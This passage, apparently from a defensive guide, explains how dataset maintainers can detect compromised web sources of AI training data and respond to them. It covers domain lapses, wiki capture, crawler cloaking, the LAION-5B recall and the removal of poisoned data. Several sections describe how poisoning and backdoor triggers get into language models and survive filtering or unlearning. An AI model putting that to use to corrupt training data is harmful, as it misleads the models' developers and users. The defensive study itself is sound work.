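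A respected programmer's blog could keep publishing accurate articles for people while supplying faulty code to crawlers. The owner would still control the site and hold it to the same standards, and may see the faulty code as a fair response to companies that copy the blog without permission. Readers would have no reason to complain, so a maintainer can't use the site's reputation among them to judge what a crawler will receive.

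### Slow capture of a wiki

A group can also gain control of a shared source gradually, by winning its elected posts and wearing out the people who disagree. For example, a small group of nationalist administrators dominated the Croatian Wikipedia for most of the 2010s, and its articles on the Second World War played down the crimes of Croatia's fascist government.

In 2021, the Wikimedia Foundation banned seven experienced users over suspected infiltration of Chinese Wikipedia, after investigating a group of almost 300 known as Wikimedians of Mainland China (Hong Kong Free Press, 2021). A Foundation vice president said the "infiltration" extended to elected bodies and to positions with access to personal information. Earlier reports had described users canvassing outside Wikipedia to get mainland administrators elected, and editors had fought over articles on current events in Hong Kong.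 The Foundation was partly concerned about the safety of other users, so the bans do not show how much the articles had changed.

Capture is hard to detect from month to month because each edit may be small and an administrator may approve it, so it is more useful to compare articles over several years. The maintainer can compare the current text of 20 articles on disputed subjects with the text from five years ago and with other language editions. The maintainer can also use Wikipedia's published records to check who the administrators are and whether the same few people undo most of the edits they dislike.

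These signs can mislead too. A small wiki may have four administrators because only four people volunteered. Language editions can differ because their editors read different books and newspapers, and an article may have changed over five years because historians learned something new. Someone who knows the language and the subject has to read the articles to tell whether something is wrong. That is expensive, but a few days of an expert's time may be worth the cost for a language in which Wikipedia supplies much of the training text.

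### Signals and what they can be mistaken for

The table lists the main signs that an account or owner has changed, and whether someone outside the platform can see them.

| Signal | Visible to a dataset maker? | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden rise in posting | Yes, from public dates | An emergency, or repairs to many packages at once |
| New style or topic | Yes, from saved copies | A new writer or a new interest |
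| New device, email address or recovery code | Usually only the platform sees it | A new laptop or a lost phone |
| Release by an unusual route | Yes, on many registries | A broken build system |
| Complaints from users | Yes, unless someone deletes them | A feud or a mistaken accusation |
| Different text for crawlers and readers | Yes, by downloading the page twice | Regional versions, or scripts that a crawler doesn't run |

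A burst of activity is the easiest sign to measure. Junon's account published altered versions of many popular packages in a short time, which is partly why an outsider noticed so quickly. But the owner's clean release of debug five days later was also unscheduled and added no features, so a program that watched only the timing and size of releases might have flagged the repair as well as the attack. Similarly, the county's health department may publish more about wells in the week after a flood than in the previous year.

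Even a dramatic burst of unusual activity can be an accident. On 5 March 2026, accounts with advanced powers began posting the Russian for "closing the project" across Meta-Wiki, the site where Wikimedia's volunteers coordinate their work. Some volunteers feared that a government was attacking Wikipedia, and administrators stopped all editing on Wikimedia's sites for about an hour. The Signpost (2026) reports that a Wikimedia employee had accidentally run an old malicious script during a security review. A contributor to *User and site scripts are globally disabled* (2026), a page on Wikimedia's public work tracker, Phabricator, assured worried users that nobody was attacking the projects.

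The alarm correctly flagged the messages, but it also cast suspicion on account owners who had done nothing wrong. A developer who collected Meta-Wiki during that hour should discard the messages, whatever caused them, but should not stop trusting the accounts that posted them. The maintainer should decide separately whether to keep the text and whether to keep trusting the account.

Changes in style are even less reliable signs of compromise. In October 2022, a Wikipedia administrator who had been inactive for some time posted a comment so offensive and out of character that a colleague blocked the account, believing it had been hijacked. According to JPxG, the administrator then confirmed writing it. An organisation's style also changes when it hires a new press officer or starts using a language model to draft its pages, as many now do.

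Platforms' private evidence, such as network addresses and devices, should be better, but it can also mislead them. In November 2022, Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee, which rules on serious disputes, removed an administrator's powers because someone had harassed another editor from a network address that only this administrator's account had used. The harasser's device, however, was one the administrator had never used before. About three weeks later, the committee accepted the administrator's explanation and restored the powers. Platforms can also miss a real intruder who works from the owner's own computer, because the device is familiar.

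For software, how a release arrives is often more informative. Many projects publish their code on GitHub and then send each release to a registry. The two bad versions of axios had no matching release on GitHub. Willison (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack on Axios Pulls Malicious Dependency from npm*, calls this a useful sign that a release may be malicious. Eriksen noticed the same kind of mismatch in September 2025, when the altered packages didn't come from where he expected.

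A newer system called trusted publishing makes this sign clearer. The registry accepts releases from the project's own automated build process, which proves its identity each time, so the project no longer has to store a password that someone could steal. If a package suddenly stops using the system, programmers take that as a reason to investigate. Dataset makers can check for the same change, although it may only mean that the build process broke and a maintainer published an urgent fix by hand.

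Even a small error rate produces many false alarms on a big platform. GitHub reports that npm receives over 30,000 packages a day and that hundreds of them contain malicious code. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of 30,000 honest packages, it would disrupt 300 publishers every day. A person therefore confirms each detection before npm acts. Dataset makers can tolerate more false alarms, because an honest programmer loses nothing when a training set leaves out one release.

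Public complaints from users led to the discovery of several of these problems. Complaints are most useful when they include checkable evidence, such as links to the altered pages on archive.today. The maintainer should also look for complaints outside the source's own site, where a hijacker may be deleting them. The warning to Junon came through Bluesky, and Hacker News users discussed archive.today's attack before Wikipedia's editors did. Complaints can also come from rivals or people who are mistaken, so an accusation without evidence justifies checking the source but not dropping it.

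The maintainer can check whether a site treats crawlers differently by fetching the same page twice within a few minutes, once with the crawler and once with an ordinary browser on another network, and comparing the main text. Most differences will be harmless. A news site may show a different edition in each country, and a shop may change its prices between the two visits. Common Crawl's copy will lack any text that a script loads. A site may also refuse crawlers by sending them an error message or an empty page, and the developer should respect that refusal.

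A full, fluent page that the crawler receives but no reader would see is more suspicious. The comparison should also cover the links on each page, because Poison Fountain asks site owners to hide links to the corrupted text, and the visible article may be identical in both copies. Many legitimate pages also contain hidden links, for example in folded menus or for screen readers, so the maintainer has to open a few of the linked pages and read them. If a linked page contains code, someone may have to run it to find the errors.

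## Combining the checks into a monitoring routine

A workable routine runs automatic checks that use few resources on every source and reserves human review for the sources near the top of the two risk lists. Running every check on every source would produce more warnings than anyone could read. The maintainer also needs a rule for how much evidence justifies an investigation, because most warnings will have an innocent cause.

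### When to check, and how often

The table suggests a schedule. The intervals are a judgement, since nobody seems to have tested one schedule against another.

| Stage | High-risk sources | Other sources |
|---|---|---|
| At approval | A person confirms who controls the source, reads sample pages, and saves copies and hashes | Software checks the blocklist and stores the registration date |
| Before each collection | Repeat the check on control within a week of the start | Look up every domain and compare the results with the last pass |
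| Between collections | Check registration, certificates and account notices weekly, and compare the text monthly | Check registration every three months for domains that supply a lot of repeated text |
| Before training | Review changed pages, look for later reverts and complaints, and verify hashes | Run the latest blocklist again and read a random sample |

Every later check can use the copies from the approval stage as a baseline. The maintainer should compare each month's text with the approved version as well as with the previous month's, because month-to-month comparisons can miss slow drift. If a site replaces 2% of its original text every month and the alarm goes off at 5%, the monthly comparison never triggers it, even though 48% of the approved text is gone after two years.

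A crawl can take two weeks, and a domain can change hands during that time, so the registration check is worth repeating just after the crawl ends. If the creation date is the same before and after, nobody re-registered the domain in between. Developers who use Common Crawl's archive don't choose when the crawl happens, but they can compare each page's capture date with the domain's registration history.

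Checks between collections help date a change. If the county's domain passes a check on 1 May and fails on 1 June, the maintainer may have to distrust everything captured in May. A weekly check narrows the doubtful period to seven days. It also gives the maintainer several chances to notice a lapse during the 35 days before most domains become available to a new owner.

The last stage matters because other people may find problems during the months or years that can pass between collection and training. *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* measured how long malicious domains took after registration to appear on VirusTotal, a service that combines the results of many security scanners. For domains that attackers had apparently registered themselves, the median was 60 days, and a tenth took more than 403 days. A blocklist from the day of collection will therefore lack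 many domains that a later one includes. These figures probably overstate the delay in detection, because some domains sit unused for a while after registration.

The schedule is practical if the high-risk list is short. If a person spends 15 minutes a month on each of 200 sources, the work takes 50 hours a month, about a third of a full-time job. Checking a million domains this way would take 250,000 hours a month.

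### What the search for past attacks shows about single signals

Carlini and colleagues searched for past attacks by looking for domains with both changed images and a new owner. Their counts show how these signals behave at scale.

The images in LAION-400M came from 5.6 million domains. The researchers compared the original release, from November 2021, with their own downloads from April and August 2022. By April, 4.1 million domains had at least one changed image, and by August 4.2 million did. An alarm based on changed images alone would have flagged about three quarters of the domains. The test was strict, because it counted an image as changed if its similarity to the original fell below 0.99 on a scale where 1 means identical. A lower threshold would have flagged fewer domains, but it could have missed small, deliberate changes.

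The researchers found no domain in LAION-400M with both changes. Many of the domains they examined still had their original owners, and others were for sale. In Conceptual Captions, they found one domain with both changes, which a speculator used for adverts. When they compared exact hashes, they found three.

None of these three alarms was caused by an attack, but one was caused by a real change of control that would have put adverts into a training set. A person can easily check three alarms, but not 4.1 million.

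The search can't show that such attacks are rare today. It covered only two datasets, and its last download of LAION-400M was in August 2022, before the paper made the method public. The researchers also examined only a few thousand of the LAION-400M domains with changed images. If they examined a random sample of 3,000 (an assumed figure) and found none malicious, then by a standard statistical rule the true share is below about 0.1% (3 in 3,000), with 95% confidence. As many as about 4,200 of the 4.2 million domains could still be malicious.

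### The arithmetic of false alarms

Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms when compromised domains are rare. Suppose 100 of a million domains are compromised, and a test detects 90% of these but also flags 1% of the rest. It will flag 90 compromised domains and about 10,000 uncompromised ones.

The share of alarms that are real is

p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of domains that are compromised, d is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate. Here that comes to 0.9%, so a reviewer would open more than a hundred files to find one real problem.

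A second test of the same quality can help a lot if its mistakes are independent of the first test's. The table compares three ways to use the tests.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Compromised domains found | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first test flags the domain | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Both tests flag it | 81 | about 100 | 45% |
| At least one test flags it | 99 | about 19,900 | 0.5% |

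At ten minutes per alarm, a reviewer would need about 1,680 hours for the first rule and 30 hours for the second. However, the developer misses 19 compromised domains under the second rule, compared with 10 under the first.

For a list of 200 high-risk sources, the developer can raise an alarm whenever either test flags a source. This would produce about four false alarms per round, which a person can easily handle. For the rest of the web, the developer has to require both tests to agree and should run them less often, because a hundred new false alarms a week would add up to 5,200 in a year.

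### Why real signals are not independent

The figure of 100 false alarms assumes that honest sites fail the two tests independently. But one ordinary event can make an honest site fail several tests. When the county moves its website to a new hosting company, the name servers, certificate, server address and page layout may all change in the same week.

If the second test flags 20% of the honest sites that failed the first, instead of 1%, about 2,000 false alarms remain instead of 100, and only 4% of the alarms are real. A maintainer who had planned for 30 hours of reviewing would need nearly 350.

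Different checks can also miss the same attack. An attacker who logs in with a stolen password can edit a page without changing the domain's registration, name servers or certificate, so another check on the domain would not help. The maintainer needs a different kind of evidence, such as the text of the page or a call to the person who supposedly wrote it.

Signals work best in combination when they have different innocent explanations. A new certificate and new name servers add little to each other, because a change of hosting company explains both. A new creation date and a new subject are stronger evidence together, since an honest owner who changes the site's subject has no need to register the domain again. The search for past attacks worked for the same reason, since owners' decisions to resize their pictures usually have nothing to do with their registrations. Even this pair isn't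 fully independent, because an organisation that neglects its site may let the registration lapse and then rebuild everything when it recovers the name.

Checking whether a site shares a server address with malicious sites adds very little. *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* found that eight of the ten addresses serving the most malicious domains belonged to Cloudflare, which also carries traffic for a huge number of legitimate sites. The top two addresses each served over 230,000 malicious domains. Rejecting every site that shares these addresses would exclude much of the ordinary web.

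A domain's age is also poor evidence that it is safe. Of the 1.52 million malicious domains in the study, about 159,000 were at least three years old. The researchers classified these as legitimate sites that attackers had misused, though they inferred this from age alone. Most domains on an allowlist are probably old too, so a test that mainly flags new domains would be of little use to the maintainer.

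The 90% and 1% in the example are invented, and a maintainer should measure the rates of their own tests. To estimate the false alarm rate, they could run the tests on a few hundred sources whose owners have confirmed that nothing has changed. To estimate the detection rate, they could use saved records to replay known cases, such as the sale of TUAW or the lapse of WECB.fm, and see which tests would have flagged them. Known cases are probably easier to detect than unknown ones, so the measured detection rate is likely to be too high.

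### What the security agencies advise

The most detailed official advice is guidance released on 22 May 2025 by the NSA, CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. According to the NSA (2025), it is especially relevant to defence and national security organisations that already use AI, but much of it applies equally to companies that train models.

The agencies ask dataset makers to download their listed content again from time to time and check for changes. If something has changed, the maker should confirm the new version is clean, and either remove the item or flag it for further review. This puts the work on one organisation instead of on every user. It also adds a check for changes between a dataset's release and the next developer's download, which few dataset makers seem to do now.

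The NSA guidance also recommends that the original data be digitally signed and that each person who revises the data sign their revision. A signature is a code computed from a file with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A hash shows only that a file is unchanged, whereas a signature also shows whose key approved it. The records should go into a log that people can add to but not rewrite. If someone later finds that a bad page entered the dataset in March, the log will show who accepted it.

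Before each training run, the developer should verify the database's certificate. If the check fails, the agencies advise stopping the run and auditing the whole database for changes. They also advise cleaning the data before every process that adjusts the model, including fine-tuning. This is sensible because a fine-tuning set may be small and come from a single source, so any bad text could make up a larger share of it.

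All of these measures protect data after someone has accepted it. A signature on the county's page shows that an employee of the developer approved the page, but its advice could still be wrong.

The agencies also suggest adding more clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples, but this advice fits the evidence less well. Experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest that extra clean text does little against a hidden trigger, though it may still help against false claims about familiar subjects.

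The guidance also suggests that slow changes in a system's data or performance are probably ordinary drift, while abrupt ones are more likely to be an attack. This rule may be reasonable for monitoring a finished system, but it is unreliable for judging sources. The contributor who planted a backdoor in XZ Utils spent about two years earning trust, and the Croatian Wikipedia changed over most of a decade, while most sudden changes to a website are probably redesigns.

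The agencies call filtering bad data from the web a "best-effort endeavor" and say prescribing exact methods is currently impractical. They also advise organisations that can't properly check web-crawled data not to use it until better ways to establish trust exist. Taken literally, this advice would rule out the largest source of text for most language models, since nobody can read billions of pages. It is more realistic for a hospital or military office that needs a small model and can choose its documents.

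### Agreement among many sites

For ordinary web crawls, the agencies recommend relying on agreement between sites instead of deciding which domains to trust. Their example, which comes from Carlini and colleagues, is to accept an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. An attacker would then have to control many sites instead of one.

Comparing sites works if they are independent. Suppose each of three sites has a 5% chance of giving the wrong safety limit for nitrate. If they got their figures separately, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 8,000. If two of them copied the third, that chance is still 1 in 20.

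Copying is very common on the web. Removing exact copies cut the *Olmo 3* collection by about two thirds. Many of those copies were probably repeated captures of the same page, but others were identical text on different sites. Newspapers print the same agency reports, and companies send one press release to hundreds of outlets.

Some networks consist largely of copies or of sites under one owner. The pro-Kremlin Pravda network has well over 100 sites, so a rule that required agreement among 20 sites could accept a claim that only this network had published. Most of the Chinese state media text that Waight and colleagues traced was outside known government and news domains, and a simple count of domains would have treated many of those copies as separate support.

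A developer can improve the count by grouping sites that share an owner or long passages of text, and counting each group once. This would catch crude copying, but hidden registration records make common ownership hard to establish, and a language model can reword an article so that no long passage matches. The number of groups is therefore only an upper limit on the number of independent sources. The developer also has to count before removing duplicates, because removing them may leave only one copy of a text.

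Requiring sites to agree can also remove good text. The county may be the only source for the depth of its wells, so a rule that required five sites to agree would drop its page. When the state lowers its nitrate limit, the first sites to publish the new figure will disagree with those that still have the old one. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that any such method depends on how a particular model uses the content, and they leave the details to later work.

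Comparing sources is more useful for deciding what to check than for deciding what to accept. If the county's nitrate limit differs from the state's, someone should find out why. If the two match, the county may have copied the state's figure, so the match doesn't show that they reached it independently.

### Domain lists under European law

People outside a company could help with monitoring if they knew which sources it used. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. They must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which includes a list of domains. The summary is mainly meant to help copyright holders and others exercise their legal rights, but researchers could also check the listed domains for lapsed registrations and new owners.

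Large developers must list the top 10% of the domains they crawled, ranked by the amount of content taken. Smaller developers must list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

The list has three weaknesses as a monitoring tool. It covers only sites that the developer crawled or paid someone to crawl. Text from a ready-made collection such as Common Crawl goes in another part of the form, where the developer names the collection but not the sites in it. Ranking by size also favours the geological survey with its long reports over the gardening wiki with its many short, editable pages. And the form doesn't cover the exact mix of sources, so outsiders couldn't tell which sites the developer repeated seven times.

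The lists could also be out of date. A developer who trains a published model further must update the model's summary every six months, or sooner if the new data changes the summary significantly, but a domain can lapse and get a new owner in less than three months. The lists would therefore be better for auditing old training data than for early warning.

So far, outsiders have had few public summaries of training content to check. In a January 2026 search, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz found four, along with a similar document from Microsoft (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The obligation to publish one already applied to new models, but the EU's AI Office could not yet enforce it.

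Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Five days later, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, reviewed 39 summaries. No developer had named the specific websites it crawled. Most said they used well-known collections such as Common Crawl but didn't give the version, which would at least have let an outsider look up the sites in Common Crawl's public archive.

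The AI Accountability Lab's count has since risen to 80 summaries, with 46 models still missing one (*GPAI Training Transparency*). The Lab grades each summary on how clear and complete it is, and on how useful it is to someone who wants to act on it. The table shows some of the grades.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
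| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | C | C |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |

These grades measure how well a developer filled in the form, not how carefully it chose or checked its sources. Blankvoort and colleagues, who designed the method, skip questions that don't apply. A developer that didn't crawl the web therefore has less to disclose and can more easily get a high grade. Bria AI, for example, did well with a summary that describes training only on licensed data.

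The disclosures may improve. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal questions to developers on 24 August 2026. It has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

### What developers disclose about their own monitoring

The European form has no question about whether a developer checks its sources for changes. The part on data processing covers only copyright opt-outs and the removal of illegal content. A developer could complete every field without saying whether it had rechecked a source after approving it.

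Developers' answers to related questions are often vague. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* describes the company's unnamed private datasets as covering "a diverse set of domains and contexts". The AI Accountability Lab found that Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain measures against illegal content, which leaves open whether it did. Developers also rarely explained what they do when someone takes down a public dataset they have used.

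The Allen Institute discloses far more than most developers, including its filters, its weights and the number of pages left after each step. But these records cover how it built the dataset once, and include little about how it monitors the sources afterwards. None of the large developers seems to have published a monitoring schedule, a false alarm rate or a count of the sources it has dropped because they changed. They may well do this work in private, but outsiders can't tell how often a company checks its sources, or whether it checks them at all.

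More disclosure might not solve this. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), by researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere, compares disclosure rules to nutrition labels and finds that policymakers have made little use of research on which disclosures work. For monitoring, a few specific facts would be more useful than a long description. They include the date of the last check on high-risk sources, the number of alarms and the number of sources removed.

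### How much to reveal

Openness clearly helps security. Carlini and colleagues could count the expired domains in ten datasets and warn the makers because the indexes were public. Six of those datasets now have hashes as a result. Outsiders also noticed the altered npm packages and the fake staff of the Ashland Daily Tidings. A company that keeps its list of sources secret has to find every such problem itself.

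But an attacker can also learn from a public list which sites a developer trusts. The attacker in Carlini and colleagues' study needed no information beyond the published index. The risk is greatest for an index whose content users haven't yet downloaded. A list of the sites in a finished snapshot can't help anyone alter that snapshot, but an attacker may be able to use it to predict where the developer will collect text next.

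How much an attacker can learn from a list also depends on which sites it names. Anyone can guess that models train on Wikipedia, large newspapers and popular forums, and Common Crawl already publishes its archive and domain rankings. An attacker would learn almost nothing new from seeing these sites listed. They would learn more from the name of a small site that gets special treatment, such as an exemption from filters or several copies of every page, especially if few people would notice a change there.

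A reasonable compromise is to publish the names of the largest sources and the collection dates, and to keep the weights, exemptions and alarm thresholds private. An independent auditor could inspect the full list in confidence. The public would have to trust the auditor, but at least one person outside the company would have looked for lapsed domains and sources that nobody had checked for years.

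Developers can also answer questions about single sites without publishing the whole list. The European Commission recommends, but doesn't require, that developers tell copyright holders on request whether they used content from a particular domain. Answering these requests could also help with monitoring if the developer first confirmed that the person asking represented the site. Otherwise an attacker could find out what is on the list by asking about one domain after another.

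A developer can contact the publishers of its most important sources without waiting to be asked. For example, it could tell the county that it uses the pages on wells and ask for a warning before the department moves them or gives up the domain. The county has no duty to reply, but an email takes little effort, and the county will know its plans before any outside check can detect them.

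## What to do when a trusted source has gone bad

Suppose the county writes to the developer on 20 June to report that an intruder with a stolen password has changed its advice on testing wells. The developer should stop collecting from the site that day, before anyone knows exactly what happened. If the report turns out to be wrong, the developer misses a few weeks of new text from one site, most of which the crawler can collect later. The pause has to cover every route into the training data, including crawl archives and ready-made datasets that the developer has not yet downloaded.

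Developers should quarantine pages already in storage, keeping them out of training runs but not deleting them yet. The NSA guidance advises developers not to store suspicious data, which makes sense for data they haven't accepted. After an incident, though, they need the bad pages to search for other copies and to test models.

### Dating the change

If a stranger registers a lapsed domain, the domain's creation date shows when it changed hands. A stolen password leaves no such public record, so the maintainer has to narrow down the date by checking captures between the last one known to be good and the first known to be bad. The table shows how this might look for the county, with invented dates.

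| Captured | Evidence | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 May | The wells page matches the approved text, and the county finds no earlier sign of the intruder | Keep |
| 5 May to 7 June | The intruder may already have had access | Quarantine |
| 8 June until the county regains the account | The wells page contains the false advice | Drop |

The middle period is the hardest to judge, because the intruder could have edited other pages before changing the one on wells. The county's login records might show whether that happened. If a source has drifted slowly, there may be no single date when it went bad. The maintainer can then go back to the last version that somebody read and approved, although this discards some good text.

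Rollback, or returning to an earlier version, can be difficult. *Olmo 3* keeps only the latest of several near-identical captures, and a developer who does the same may keep the altered page and discard the good one. Deleting the altered page would then leave no version, and the developer would have to fetch the May capture from the raw archive.

### What a dataset's date can prove

A dataset's date may be a poor guide to the age of its text. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023 and measured how well language models predicted each version. They call the date of the best-predicted version the model's effective cutoff.

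The RedPajama models were trained on a Wikipedia dump from March 2023, but they best predicted versions of Wikipedia articles from mid-2019. The researchers searched the training data and found that over 80% of its Wikipedia documents matched versions from before 2023. Recent Common Crawl archives contained a lot of old text, and deduplication had missed copies that differed slightly, such as in spacing or citation numbers. New York Times articles showed no such gap, presumably because newspapers seldom revise old articles. The models in the study came out by early 2024, and newer pipelines may remove more of these copies.

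A stated date can still show that some datasets are unaffected. A snapshot finished before the intruder got in can't contain the intruder's text. A later snapshot may contain the bad version, the good one or both, so someone has to check its contents. An early date on a dataset index doesn't show that a user's copy is unaffected, because the user may have downloaded the listed content after the change.

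Searching by domain misses copies of the bad pages on other sites. RefinedWeb, the dataset behind the Falcon models, excluded wikipedia.org, but Cheng and colleagues still found Wikipedia articles in it that other sites had copied. The developer should search all stored datasets for distinctive passages from the bad pages. This will miss paraphrases, such as questions and answers that a model wrote from a page, so the developer also needs a record of which datasets were made from which others.

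The same record should cover models. The NSA guidance advises developers to track the data behind each line of models, because a fault in one model can affect others built on it.

### The recall of LAION-5B

The withdrawal of the image index LAION-5B shows how these steps work in practice. The index had contained illegal links from the start rather than going bad later, but LAION faced the same problem of existing copies and models already trained on the data.

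The search behind the recall began in about September 2023, according to its leader, David Thiel, in Tech Policy Press' *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) combined hash matching with searches for similar images and automatic classifiers. LAION took its datasets offline on 19 December and later complained that it had heard of the findings from the press, only a day before the report's release.

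According to The Decoder's *Researchers find child abuse images in training data for AI image generators*, LAION first hoped to finish its review in the second half of January 2024. It released the cleaned index on 30 August, more than eight months after the withdrawal. It spent part of that time obtaining lists of known illegal images, which arrived between February and April.

| Supplier of the list | Hashes supplied | Matching links in LAION-5B |
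|---|---|---|
| Internet Watch Foundation | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Stanford Internet Observatory | 3,114 | 1,714 |
| All three, counting each link once | About 16.2 million | 2,236 |

Even Stanford's list, which found the most links, missed 522. A developer who relied on one outside list would have declared the index clean too early. LAION also calls the total an upper limit on the links that still led to illegal images, because many were probably dead.

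In December, LAION told users of old copies to delete them or remove the suspect material themselves. Stanford advised anyone who had built training sets from the index to "delete them or work with intermediaries to clean the material" (Fortune, 2023). After talking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, LAION (2023) announced that European law required the immediate deletion of such images, which ruled out quarantining them. Gupta (2024), in *LAION and the Challenges of Preventing AI-Generated CSAM*, urged everyone working on generative AI to search their servers for affected datasets and for models derived from them.

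From August, users could also clean an old copy by deleting every entry that was missing from the new index. The 2,236 illegal links are hard to pick out from the deleted entries because LAION had also removed about 65 million entries that its filters rated as probably unsafe, so only roughly one deleted entry in 29,000 is an illegal link.

LAION couldn't delete images that other people had already downloaded. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* points out that an open dataset is hard to clean or stop when no central body hosts the data.

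It also could not withdraw the models already trained on the original index. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Thiel praised the cleaned index but wanted the "tainted models" withdrawn next. One of them, Stable Diffusion 1.5, stayed on the model-sharing site Hugging Face until its developer, Runway, removed it the day before the cleaned index came out. People had downloaded it from there over six million times in the previous month, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). It was still available on another site, Civitai, along with hundreds of models derived from it.

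Copies of a dataset can spread for years before anyone finds a problem. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection found more than 120 images of known victims in NudeNet, a dataset of over 700,000 pictures for training nudity detectors. 404 Media's *AI Dataset for Detecting Nudity Contained Child Sexual Abuse Images* reports that NudeNet had been available since June 2019 and that more than 250 academic works had used or cited it. The Centre wants distributors to give users a way to report illegal content in a dataset, which would at least shorten the delay before a problem is found.

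### Deciding whether a model is affected

The developer should first check the text that the model actually trained on. If the filters removed every altered page, the model needs no repair. If a few pages got through, the response should depend on their number and content. For a single false page about wells, it would be reasonable to leave the model alone and correct the data for the next model.

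If many pages got through, the developer can ask the same questions of the model trained on them and of one trained without them. A clear difference in their answers is a reason to act. Similar answers don't rule out a backdoor, but the developer may be able to find its trigger in the quarantined pages and test for it.

A developer can train the model further on clean text, try to remove the effect of the bad pages (called unlearning), or retrain the model without them. *Delta-Influence* (2024) explains that unlearning ideally produces a model equivalent to one retrained from scratch without the unwanted data.

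### Tests of unlearning

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight unlearning methods under favourable conditions. They gave each method the exact list of bad training examples and up to 10% of the computing used for the original training. In one experiment, they altered some of a small image classifier's 50,000 training images to lower its overall accuracy. The table shows the share of test images the classifier then labelled correctly.

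| Treatment | 750 altered images | 1,250 altered images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 69.6% |
| Further training on the clean images | 87.7% | 86.7% |
| SCRUB, which trains a new copy of the model to imitate the old one except on the bad images | 85.5% | 84.2% |
| Further training of the last layers only | 71.2% | 63.8% |
| Retraining the last layers from scratch | 49.9% | 43.3% |
| Reversing the training on the bad images | 10% | 10% |
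| Retraining without the bad images | 89.2% | 89.2% |

Further training on clean images recovered 80% to 87% of the lost accuracy. Three other treatments made the model perform worse than it had without treatment, and one of these lowered its accuracy to the level of random guessing among the ten possible labels.

Further training usually failed against poison with a narrower aim. The researchers altered 1.5% of the training data to make the image classifier mislabel chosen pictures, or to make GPT-2, an old language model, misjudge film reviews that contained a trigger word. None of the methods they tried fully removed either effect. A method that helped with one model or type of poison often failed with another. *MUBox* (2025), a later comparison on the same set of images, also found that success varied greatly with the type and amount of poison.

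Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons why the damage is hard to undo. Bad examples move a model further than the same number of ordinary ones, so undoing their effect takes more training. They also seem to move it in a direction that clean examples barely affect, so more clean training doesn't push it back. The researchers checked these ideas only on much simpler models, but the second would help explain Souly and colleagues' finding that extra clean text did little against a backdoor.

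The results also show that a developer can easily choose the wrong test of success. A standard test, which checks whether a model still seems to recognise particular training examples, suggested that most of the methods had worked. A more sensitive test found traces of the bad data after every method. The developer should therefore also test for the harmful behaviour itself.

### Whether only retraining works

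In the experiments, no cheaper method reliably matched a full retrain, even with a complete list of the bad examples. But training on clean data repaired most of the general damage to the image classifier, and ordinary instruction tuning weakens some kinds of slant. DFRLab wrote in its audit of Common Crawl that once harmful content is in a model, "the only fix is a full (and extremely expensive) retrain", but it didn't test this claim, and the experiments support only part of it.

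Retraining can also fail, because a developer rarely has a complete list of the bad data. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, researchers manipulated 1% of the training data and then retrained without the manipulated data they had identified. Retraining didn't remove the harm even when they had identified 80% of the manipulated data.

Suppose, for example, that someone altered 2,000 pages of the gardening wiki described earlier to plant a backdoor, and the developer found 80% of them. That would leave 400, more than the 250 that were enough to create a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. The developer would have to find 95% to get down to 100, the number at which those researchers saw no backdoor.

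In the same study, Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), which takes less computation than retraining, succeeded where retraining had failed. SSD finds the parts of a model that matter much more to the bad examples than to the rest of the data, and weakens them. It removed a simple backdoor when the researchers had identified only 10% of the manipulated data. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) improved on SSD, cutting the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. However, SSD was among the methods that failed to remove the narrower poison from Pawelczyk and colleagues' image classifier, so its success may depend on how simple the backdoor is.

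DFRLab's claim therefore overstates both how hard simple cases are to fix and how well retraining works. It is still a sensible default for a serious backdoor in a large language model, because the largest model that Pawelczyk and colleagues tested had only 355 million parameters. If a source has filled up with junk, further training on clean text is a reasonable first step.

A developer can sometimes retrain a model without starting again. If the bad pages entered only during fine-tuning or another late stage, the developer can return to a copy of the model saved before that stage and repeat the training from there. This doesn't work if the pages were mixed into the data from the beginning.

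### When to trust a source again

A source's chance of regaining trust should depend mainly on who caused the problem. The county was the victim of a thief, so its earlier record still counts. The maintainer can resume collection once the county has secured the account and restored its pages, and someone has compared the restored pages with the approved copies. Captures from the bad period should stay out of the training data permanently.

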